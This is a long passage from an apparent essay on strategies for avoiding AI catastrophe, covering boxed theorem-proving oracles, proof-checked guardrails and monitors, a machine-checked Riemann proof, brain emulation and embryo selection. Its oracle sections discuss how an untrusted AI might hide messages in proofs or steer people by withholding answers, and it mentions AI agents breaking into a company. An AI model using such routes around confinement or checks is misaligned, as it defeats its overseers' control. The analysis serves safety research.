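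He adds that an AI's ability to cause a catastrophe depends mainly on what it can do, and less on how it compares with other AI systems. The AI on the gaming PC could be far weaker than the AIs in a data centre and still kill a great many people. Even highly capable AIs in a data centre don't stop somebody from releasing a disease unless their owners have told them to prepare for it and people have carried out their plans.

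Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the people who control a defensive AI would be liable for what it did, while a hostile AI could ignore the law. A company that discovered a dangerous system on a computer abroad might have no right to shut it down. If its AI did so anyway, the public might turn against the company. The post suggests the reaction could be so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to act outside the law.

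The comparison with virus research is persuasive about how governments usually behave, but less so about how they would behave after a disaster. A frightening event can change priorities quickly, as the attack on Hugging Face did at OpenAI. Governments could also give defenders legal authority in advance, but they would have to decide who may enter whose computers and on what evidence. With millions of home computers involved, they would still face the same problem of false alarms.

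### Pressure inside the controlling group

Even if surveillance stops everyone outside the controlling group from building dangerous AI, the group still has to use the time it gains well. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that pressure may then come from inside the group. The post's writer wants more research on what goals a superintelligence should have.

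The post's main example assumes the easiest possible conditions for a team of people with enhanced intelligence. A limited AI has uploaded them and permanently removed the threat posed by every other project. It also keeps them calm and sane, and will let them launch a superintelligence whenever a majority votes for it. The team plans to keep enhancing themselves and to study the proposed superintelligence for as long as they need.

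The newest members, who are also the most intelligent, then discover that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to remove the newest members' say in the project. The newest members could admit the change and accept that risk. But they would have a strong reason to persuade everyone to launch early, while they could still influence the details, and they would probably be very persuasive. The others might agree to a design that nobody had examined properly.

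A team able to build a superintelligence that did exactly what they specified might still specify the wrong thing. Engineers who can put a person on the Moon aren't necessarily good at predicting how the landing will affect society. The post cites a well-known proposal for an AI that would act on the combined wishes of everyone on Earth. For years, no one noticed that the proposed rule for combining those wishes gave extra influence to people who wanted to hurt others.

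The argument also applies without uploads or enhanced minds. In another of the post's examples, the public controls the limited AI and can launch a superintelligence if two thirds of voters agree. A large majority favours one design, but a minority with different values is growing. If the majority starts at 70% and loses one percentage point a year, it will fall below two thirds in a little over three years. The majority therefore has a deadline almost as tight as the one the pivotal act removed, even though no rival is threatening anyone.

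These examples show that such pressure is possible, but not how likely it is. The post acknowledges that each added detail makes a scenario less probable. A group could also protect itself with stricter rules. If a launch needed the support of 90% of voters, a 70% majority couldn't rush one through, though it might try to change the rule while it still had the votes. Commenters disagreed about whether an act that gains so little time is still pivotal. Under Arbital's definition it can be, even if the people it protects later waste the opportunity.

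Turchin's state would probably be under more pressure than the uploaded team. It would have just forced the rest of the world to submit, and its leaders would have to worry about rebellions, elections and ambitious colleagues. They would also control the only AI research still allowed. A president with two years left in office might prefer a risky superintelligence that shared the government's aims to a careful one finished under a successor.

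The AI police might not stop that president. Turchin worries that a centralised system would fail to monitor the people who run it. He suggests that a decentralised system, in which everyone could see everyone else's activities, might avoid this. But a government that had just taken control of the world would have little reason to open its laboratories to the countries it had defeated.

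## Machine-checked proof as a route

Everyone living under Turchin's AI police would have to trust the government that ran the police. Formal verification lets people use someone's work without trusting its author. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a statement is true, or that a program meets its specification. Each line of the proof must follow, by fixed rules, from earlier lines or from basic assumptions called axioms. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short program can check it line by line. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so even a dangerous AI could write it, as long as people can trust the checker.

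### The boxed oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about how tightly people could confine an AI they don't trust. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is safe only if its developers manage to give it the goal of doing nothing else, which is hard to define. After considering how an AI might escape from various kinds of confinement, they arrive at this arrangement:

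1. People choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics.
2. The AI, sealed off from the world, looks for a proof.
3. A checker tests the proof, reports whether it is valid and deletes it.

Deleting the proof keeps people from reading it, since a long proof could carry a hidden message. People then learn only one bit per theorem, so a thousand theorems give them at most 1,000 bits, about as much information as a twenty-word sentence. The AI can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, so it can mislead people only by withholding proofs it could have given.

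Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 LessWrong post, quotes an invented example from his debate with Ngo in which aliens trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers.

He thought a prover might also be safer than other powerful AI even without the box. It might memorise a vast number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself, then search further than people can, without thinking about mathematics as abstractly as they do. But he warned that people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to make tools and deal with one another, so skill at mathematics might carry over to manipulating people. He didn't claim to know how to build a safe prover.

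*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, another LessWrong post, extends the arrangement to every question in the class NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, an AI might claim that a lorry can visit fifty towns in under 3,000 kilometres, and submit a route as evidence. The checker adds up the distances and then deletes the route.

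The haulier wants the route itself, which people could recover by asking whether a short enough route begins in Leeds, then whether one begins in Leeds and continues to York, and so on. They could obtain a design for a machine in the same way, and a million-bit design would take about a million questions. But whenever the AI withheld a "yes", it would steer them towards a different design, so it could end up choosing among all the designs that met the specification. The box would keep out false claims, but not a design with a harmful property that nobody had thought to forbid.

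### A plan to buy a ban

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a use for a theorem-prover that is good at computer science:

1. Use it to earn a very large sum, perhaps more than $100 billion, from work in fields such as finance, materials science and nuclear energy.
2. Spend the money on an intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research. The AI would help by attacking common forms of encryption and finding unknown flaws in software.
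3. Persuade developers to stop, and build support for an international ban that friendly governments would enforce.

The post puts the budgets of the US National Security Agency and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion a year, so $100 billion would fund both for four years. Its writer expects a new agency to be more effective than either because it would have a single purpose and no entrenched bureaucracy.

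One commenter objected that these are two plans, one to make a lot of money and another to save the world with it. The commenter argued that many clever people already try to make money, and that a billionaire or a government could fund the agency without waiting for an AI. The writer agreed that a rich backer might be more likely.

The writer also admits to having thought much less about how to stop the research, the only step that would make the plan pivotal. Arbital lists making a billion dollars on the stock market as an event that is not pivotal, and a hundred billion would not be pivotal either unless it could be used to stop rivals. A developer that can resist a government by moving abroad can probably resist a rich agency too.

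The plan also gives up most of the box's protection. Knowing that a program has a flaw isn't enough to break into it, so the agency would need the attack itself, not just one bit. A system that can write working attacks on the world's encryption is not passively safe, even in the sealed, offline room the writer suggests.

### Proof as a condition of acting

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want people to demand a proof before any AI acts, rather than look for one theorem that saves the world. An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to harmful actions, so engineers would define precise limits on what the AI may do, which the paper calls guardrails. The AI would have to prove that each action it recommended stayed within them. This could work even if nobody understood the AI. *Provably safe systems* points out that no system, however intelligent, can prove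 a mathematical falsehood, and that checking its proofs takes little computation.

This could be pivotal if, for example, every AI chip contained a small circuit that blocked any program without a proof that it would never work with more than a hundred other chips. Nobody could then use these chips to train a very large model. The effect would resemble burning all GPUs, but hospitals and film studios could keep their computers. Governments and chipmakers would have to agree to it, and the chips already in use would remain a problem for years. Proof would therefore be most useful where countries wanted to stop training such models but couldn't check on one another.

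David Dalrymple, a computer scientist, has a more ambitious plan for using AI systems that nobody trusts:

1. People and AI systems build a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI's actions will affect.
2. People write a safety specification, which defines the outcomes the AI must avoid.
3. The AI proposes a course of action, with a proof that it meets the specification in the model.
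4. A checker tests the proof, and people go ahead only if it passes.
5. While the AI acts, a monitor compares events with the model. If they diverge, a simpler system takes over.

Dalrymple hoped to use this method to end the acute risk period. If an AI proposed an intervention too complicated for people to judge, they would rely on the proof that it avoided catastrophe. This is an attempt to answer Yudkowsky's claim that no AI output is both pivotal and safe to use after a human check. People would not have to predict all the plan's effects themselves, but they would have to describe the world and the forbidden outcomes well enough for a computer to work those effects out.

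The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop the method. The programme aimed for less than a pivotal act. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that leading AI systems could have economic impact in business and in fields where failures endanger people.

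The programme had planned to pay a team to develop the machine learning that the method needed, but cancelled that part in late 2025. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that the leading models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon exist anyway. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann is now director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by 2026 the programme was putting more of its effort into mathematical tools and had shifted its applications towards cybersecurity.

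Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because programs are already precisely defined and engineers can often say exactly what they should do. Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops the proof-checking language Lean, reports that Microsoft has used Lean to verify encryption algorithms in its SymCrypt library. This suggests a way to do the hundred million hours of software checking imagined earlier. If AI workers had to submit a proof with each program, people wouldn't have to trust each worker's judgement. Verified software would also leave hostile agents fewer ways into other people's computers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building those agents.

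### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood. The hypothesis states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. If it is true, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional written version. He had worked with what International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes as an internal version of Claude.

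Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times explained that in 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved an analogue of the hypothesis in a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work with. His proof relied on a tool from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced that tool with a chain of transformations, and Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. A sum up to a million therefore needs about a thousand links.

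Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his published timeline, which covers only six weeks. Anthropic reported that Claude had previously tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but had found other new results in the attempt. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference this time, or the model may have improved, but nobody ran the comparison that would distinguish these explanations.

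The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which gives four grounds:

- Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
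- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs, and programs that different people wrote in different languages are unlikely to share the same bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers also come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The communities ran the checks on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. They treated the proof as if an adversary had written it, as anyone using a boxed oracle would have to.

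*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein used Claude to run the check, but conventional programs did the checking, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat it. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some checks by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still running on 22 November, but those already complete had found no errors. Three days later a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

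At the end of November, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported minor technical criticisms but no documented fundamental error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

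Most of the later criticism is about understanding, not correctness. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. This lack of understanding is a serious loss to a mathematician, but someone who wants to use an untrusted AI may see it as an advantage, because people could rely on the result before they understood it.

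Arbital was right to list this theorem as non-pivotal. The proof's direct benefit is to mathematics, where it establishes many results that had assumed the hypothesis. If Claude had been a boxed oracle and the checker had deleted its proof, people would have learned only that the hypothesis was true.

But in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said that finding a proof of the hypothesis was the mathematical feat people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test with a definite result, including making better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the same process could produce material that is. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

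The event also gives little support to his old hope for a shallow prover, since Claude is a general model. Anyone who confined it to proving theorems would still have a general AI and would depend on the confinement for safety. Research on better provers might make that AI more dangerous before anyone had found a theorem worth proving.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People have to judge whether they wrote down the right statement. That judgment was unusually easy for the Riemann Hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) already included a formal version, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Checking the statement is harder with new work. At the end of November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the result, and its code compiled. But the code assumes three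 outside theorems as axioms, and Root.cz reported that somebody still had to check that it states them correctly.

Safety specifications are harder still, because no textbook contains them. Suppose engineers prove that a hospital pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams of a drug an hour. If their specification counts hours by the clock, the pump can deliver 10 milligrams at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:01. The proof is valid, but the patient receives twice the hourly limit within two minutes. An AI that searches for any behaviour meeting the specification might well find this gap, even if harming people is not its goal.

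The amount that a proof leaves open depends on what people want to verify:

| What people want to verify | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people think it means |
| An encryption program | The code does what its specification requires | Stolen keys, faulty hardware and mistakes in the specification |
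| A chip that limits AI training | The circuit design rejects programs without a valid proof | Whether the factory built that design, and whether owners have tampered with it |
| A plan to stop every rival developer | The plan avoids catastrophe in the model | How people and governments would actually respond |

Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, doubts that anyone can prove a general AI safe in the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as warning that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. New physics is probably a smaller worry than ordinary mistakes about people and machines, but both have the same effect on the guarantee. Let ε be the highest chance of catastrophe that the proof allows if the model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

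chance of catastrophe ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 5%, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most about 5%. Improving the proof until ε is one in a billion would barely change that bound. Lowering it substantially requires reducing δ, which takes evidence about the world that mathematics can't replace.

Supporters of this approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, answer that the model only has to include what might happen, without predicting exactly what will. An engineer can prove that a bridge design will stand in any wind up to 200 kilometres an hour, given the strength of the steel, without predicting the wind on a particular day. Similarly, to lower δ, a model could allow for a range of sensor errors, equipment failures and human choices, and the AI would have to prove that its plan was safe for all of them.

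However, fewer plans pass as the model allows for more possibilities. Proof suits the bridge because engineers know roughly how strong winds can get, but nobody knows a similar limit for how a nuclear power would react if it were about to lose its AI industry. A model that allowed for every plausible reaction would include nuclear war, so hardly any plan to overpower rivals would pass. Such plans could pass if the model left war out, but the proof wouldn't cover the most serious danger. Dalrymple's monitor and backup system could help if things went wrong slowly, but they couldn't recall a missile or a cloud of microscopic machines.

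The chip that limits training avoids much of this, because the proof would concern a circuit and not the behaviour of governments. A factory could still add a hidden way around the circuit, or a well-equipped owner could open the chip and disable it. Inspectors could take samples from factories and visit large data centres. The circuit would make their job easier, because a developer would have to tamper with thousands of chips without being caught. The limit would not stop dangerous AI that could run on a single gaming PC, and governments would have to agree to it.

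## Enhanced and emulated human minds

A proof checker can't tell whether a specification is the right one, so people still have to judge that. Some writers therefore propose using narrow tools to make people more capable, either by raising human intelligence or by turning human minds into software that runs faster than a brain. These enhanced or emulated researchers would then work out how to make advanced AI safe.

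### Why start with people

Enhancing or emulating human minds is attractive because people already have human values. Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI an aim such as sparing bystanders, but a decent researcher has that aim and would presumably keep it after becoming smarter. AI would only do technical work, such as tracing nerve cells through photographs, which doesn't require it to have goals.

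This route challenges Yudkowsky's third premise, that the AI must supply thinking that people lack. Its advocates agree that this thinking is needed, but they expect more capable people to supply it. The tools used to produce those people could then be passively safe even if the people were not.

Enhanced or emulated researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem before a rival caused a catastrophe. Some advocates imagine them dealing with the rivals too, with thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers watching AI projects around the world and stepping in early, which would do less damage than melting everyone's chips.

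### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's main example begins with an AI that can build molecular machines but can't model human minds in any detail, because its developers have restricted it. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to design the device without running test simulations of whole brains. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

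In one day, each of the fifty researchers gets 10,000 days, or about 27 years, which adds up to about 1,370 researcher-years. A six-month lead over rivals would give each of them about 5,000 years. Half a million ordinary researchers could also do 1,370 years of work in a day, but none of them could spend 27 years following one idea in that time.

If the fifty tested an idea by training an AI model for a month of outside time, they would wait more than 800 of their own years for the result. The operators could pause them until it arrived, but then their extra speed would give them no advantage. The example therefore works best if alignment mainly needs long thought, mathematics and small programs, and much less well if it needs large experiments.

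### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary only simulates the writer. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the brain processes that cause the writer's behaviour, so it would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

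Building one takes four steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it up and photograph it in enough detail to show individual synapses. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
3. **Model.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change, and adjust them to match recordings from living brains.
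4. **Run.** A computer runs the model, connected to a real or simulated body.

Narrow AI has helped most with reconstruction. The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Human neurons are harder to reconstruct. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces this labour by a factor of about 80, which would still leave nearly two million years. People know how to do this work but could never finish it. An AI that did it would need no goals, and people could check samples of its output.

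AI helps less with the brain model, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in *C. elegans*, which has only about 300. Physical limits will probably prevent complete recordings of large brains for a long time. Researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

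### How far the work has got

Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps of the roundworm's nervous system, but the largest complete maps are of fruit flies. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord. The map indicates that many of the fly's behaviours are controlled by local circuits in the body parts involved (AZoLifeSciences, *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections*, 2026). An emulation of the brain alone might therefore leave out part of what controls an animal's behaviour.

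The largest connectome so far by number of neurons came out in September 2026 and covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) still describes modelling it as "out of reach".

A zebrafish project may teach researchers more about building brain models, because it combines a wiring diagram with recordings of neural activity from the same animal. Such paired data are rare, and without them researchers have to guess many of a model's settings. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a draft map of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old fish. Correcting the draft is expected to take about 35 person-years of proofreading.

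A wiring diagram may prove little, as became clear in March 2026 when the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined an existing brain model to an existing virtual body. A few neurons in the model steer separate controllers, which the body's developers had trained to imitate a fly's movements. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The model hardly learns, and its vision has little effect on its behavior.

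Two weeks later, researchers used a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, lifelike walking is poor evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's mind.

Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that used 14,000 GPUs to simulate all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. It ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Nobody had mapped the connections between the neurons, so the team estimated them from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of the real number of synapses.

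### What the speed would cost

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, estimates that a faithful emulation of one person would need about 20,000 high-end GPUs, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory, and would cost about $40,000 an hour. The memo puts the emulation's top speed at about five times normal human speed.

The need to keep all the chips in step limits the model's speed. The model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times normal speed, the computer has 20 microseconds for each update, and the calculations alone take about 11. At ten times normal speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculations need. At Arbital's 10,000 times, it would have 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels about three metres. Signals couldn't cross a data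 centre in that time, so the chips couldn't stay in step. Arbital's speed would require a far more compact computer or a much simpler model of the brain.

Fifty emulations running at five times normal speed would use a million GPUs. During a two-year lead over rivals, each would work for ten subjective years, for a total of 500 researcher-years at a cost of about $35 billion. At the memo's figure of $200 an hour, 250 ordinary researchers would put in the same number of researcher-years for about $200 million. Each emulation would still have the advantage of ten consecutive years, but that is far less than 5,000.

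Many of the memo's figures were calculated with the help of the AI model Claude, and an appendix gives the width of the swollen tissue samples as 16 centimetres when the expansion factor it uses implies about 1.6. The cost estimates are therefore very rough. The conclusion that emulations would not be extremely fast is more reliable, because it depends mostly on the size of the computer and the length of each update.

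### Whether the copy would keep its values

Trust in a researcher carries over to an emulation of them only if the emulation keeps their character. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would have no friends or colleagues to vouch for it and no past behaviour to judge it by.

Learning is the hardest part to copy. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. Current scanning methods destroy the tissue, so they can't follow one set of synapses over time. If the emulators leave these changes out, the copy may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form new memories and so is useless for research. If they include the changes with slight errors, the copy may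 gradually become someone else. The memo compares this to the effects of long-term drug use and warns that the result could be "effectively drunk or insane".

High speed makes the problem worse. At Arbital's rate, a supervisor who checks on the researchers once a day is meeting people who have lived 27 years since the last visit. The operators could save a copy of each person at the start and restore it whenever that person seemed to have changed, but that would also erase what the person had learned. Frequent pauses for testing would help, but they would sacrifice some of the speed.

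Another problem with copying one trusted person many times is that the copies would think alike and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of overlooking a fatal flaw in a plan. Five independent researchers would all overlook it only about once in 3,000 cases, but five fresh copies of one researcher would probably all overlook it in about 20% of cases. Operators could also misuse copying to get the answer they want. If a copy has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe plan, at least one of a thousand copies is almost certain to approve it, and the operators could then delete the rest.

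Fifty emulated people who could each do decades of thinking a day could outplan every government, and might acquire a decisive strategic advantage without any AI's help. But they would depend completely on whoever ran their computers, who could pause, copy or alter the emulations. Either group could abuse its power, because human values include ambition and loyalty to one's own side as well as kindness.

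The memo expresses doubt that emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI systems, which developers can design, inspect and test far more thoroughly. That comparison has looked less favourable to AI since July, when AI agents from one of the most experienced developers broke into another company. Easier inspection hasn't made the models reliable. People at least have long experience of how humans behave under pressure, although none of it comes from humans living as software.

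### What a scan could give away

One of Arbital's examples of existential catastrophe begins with a brain scan detailed enough to show synaptic vesicles, the tiny packets of chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another. Researchers use the scan to work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and somebody quickly builds an AI on the same principles but without human values.

Part of the danger is that unsafe brain-like AI could arrive before the first trustworthy emulation. To emulate a particular person, scientists need that person's wiring and the general rules by which neurons learn. The wiring is different in everybody, but the rules are probably much the same, so scientists would only have to discover most of them once. A developer who just wants a powerful AI needs only the rules, because the AI doesn't have to resemble a particular person or care about people. If Byrnes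 is right about how little computing power the brain's methods need, inspectors would find it very hard to stop developers from building such an AI.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring general AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. But this is an average, so it doesn't rule out a small chance of a very large effect. The public fly connectomes haven't tested this risk, because a fly's brain may not contain the algorithms that matter. A project that scanned human brains would have good reason to keep its data secret, even though open data has helped the field progress.

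### Choosing embryos

Biological enhancement avoids most of these problems. Enhanced people would live at normal speed, and nobody could copy them or switch them off. The most developed method is embryo selection. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, a statistical program predicts a trait for each, and the couple chooses one. The program is at most a narrow AI, and it is passively safe.

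The expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = σ × *E*(*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the couple's embryos, and *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, used a σ of 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 11.5.

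The result depends almost entirely on the predictor's accuracy. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and about half of the genetic variation occurs between siblings. If the predictor explains a share *r*² of the variation in IQ, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings, σ, is therefore roughly 15 × √(*r*²/2).

| Share of IQ variation explained | σ | Gain from the best of 10 | Gain from the best of 100 |
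|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The bottom row matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure. The middle row is close to the 9-point limit for selecting one embryo in ten, which Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* from the genetic evidence of 2016 and 2017. The top row roughly matches real predictors from a few years later. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated the average gain with the technology of the time at about 2.5 points. It also found that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

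Companies have since claimed larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American firm Heliospect Genomics was offering to rank embryos by predicted intelligence and promising an increase of more than six IQ points. Nobody can confirm this directly until the children are old enough to test.

Arbital dismisses an expensive gain of 5 IQ points that doesn't work reliably on people who are already very clever. Karavani's estimate is lower than 5 points. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is 11.5 points, which would raise a child who would otherwise have scored 100 to about 112. Arbital considers it a borderline case if everyone scores at least 120. It counts enhancement as a pivotal act only if it produces people who are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive. If scores followed a normal curve all the way up, about eight people in the world would now be above 190, so a couple whose children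 would otherwise average 130 would need a gain of more than 60 points for their children to average above that level.

Small IQ gains would matter more if everybody had them. A rise of 11.5 points in the average would multiply the number of people above 145 by more than nine, and a rise of 2.5 points would multiply it by about 1.7. This could speed up research considerably, but embryo selection requires IVF, and very few children are born that way. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, with larger effects possible over several generations.

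### Stronger methods

Laboratories might produce several generations of embryos without waiting for children to grow up. They would choose the best of ten embryos, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from other selected embryos, and choose again. Five rounds at 11.5 IQ points each would add about 57 points, which would come close to Arbital's threshold. The actual gain would be somewhat smaller because each round of selection reduces the genetic variation available to the next.

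Nobody has made usable human eggs or sperm from embryonic cells in this way. The predictors also come from studies of ordinary people, so they may fail when a child has far more favourable variants than anyone studied. A selected variant might raise the risk of an illness that appears only in middle age, long after thousands of such children had been born. Unequal access could become a serious political problem, since the first families to use these methods would be rich or citizens of a state that wanted an advantage.

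Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) surveys ways to produce people well beyond the present range of intelligence. It covers brain implants, gene editing in adults and brain emulation, but favours changing the genes that children inherit. One reason to prefer this is that an embryo starts as a single cell, so changes made then are present throughout the brain as it develops. In an adult, an editing tool would have to reach billions of neurons safely, and many of the genes involved may already have had their effect in childhood. But methods that worked on adults would be much faster, because the people they enhanced might already be researchers.

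### Twenty years

Children selected in 2027 would begin doing research in about 2050. The stronger methods would take longer because they have yet to be developed. Emulation is no quicker at present rates of progress. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it might take 20 to 50 years longer. He began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure that emulation will help.

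The memo predicts general AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten (by about 2036). Even if it took until 2050, children selected now would only be starting their careers. General AI could speed up work on emulation, but the memo estimates that emulation would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, because laboratories would have to grow neurons, process tissue and test the method on mice. By then the AI would already be doing the kind of research that people had wanted emulations for. The memo concludes that emulations could matter only if the world had stopped developing AI further. It estimates about a 1% chance that governments would maintain such a halt and that emulations would also prove useful.

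Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same mismatch in timing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI and suggest using the time to make people smarter. Enhanced researchers would arrive too late without the halt, but they would be needed to make better use of the time it gained. Governments would have to stop rivals first, so enhancement is no longer a way to stop them under this plan.

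The halt would also have to cover research on algorithms. If the computation needed for a given result kept halving every 15 months, a project that needed 10,000 chips at the start would need less than one chip twenty years later, when the first selected children would still be in training.

A longer halt is also more likely to collapse. If it had a 3% chance of failing each year, it would have about an 86% chance of lasting five years but only a 54% chance of lasting twenty. A treatment for adults, if anyone can find one, would therefore be more valuable than embryo selection of equal strength.

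## Using limited AI to solve alignment

Children selected for high intelligence would probably grow up too late to work on alignment, but AI systems can already do some research. Several writers therefore propose using a limited AI to do the safety research that would later make powerful AI safe. The AI would produce papers, experiments and training methods, but it wouldn't stop any rival itself. People would decide how to use its work.

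### Asking a model to predict good research

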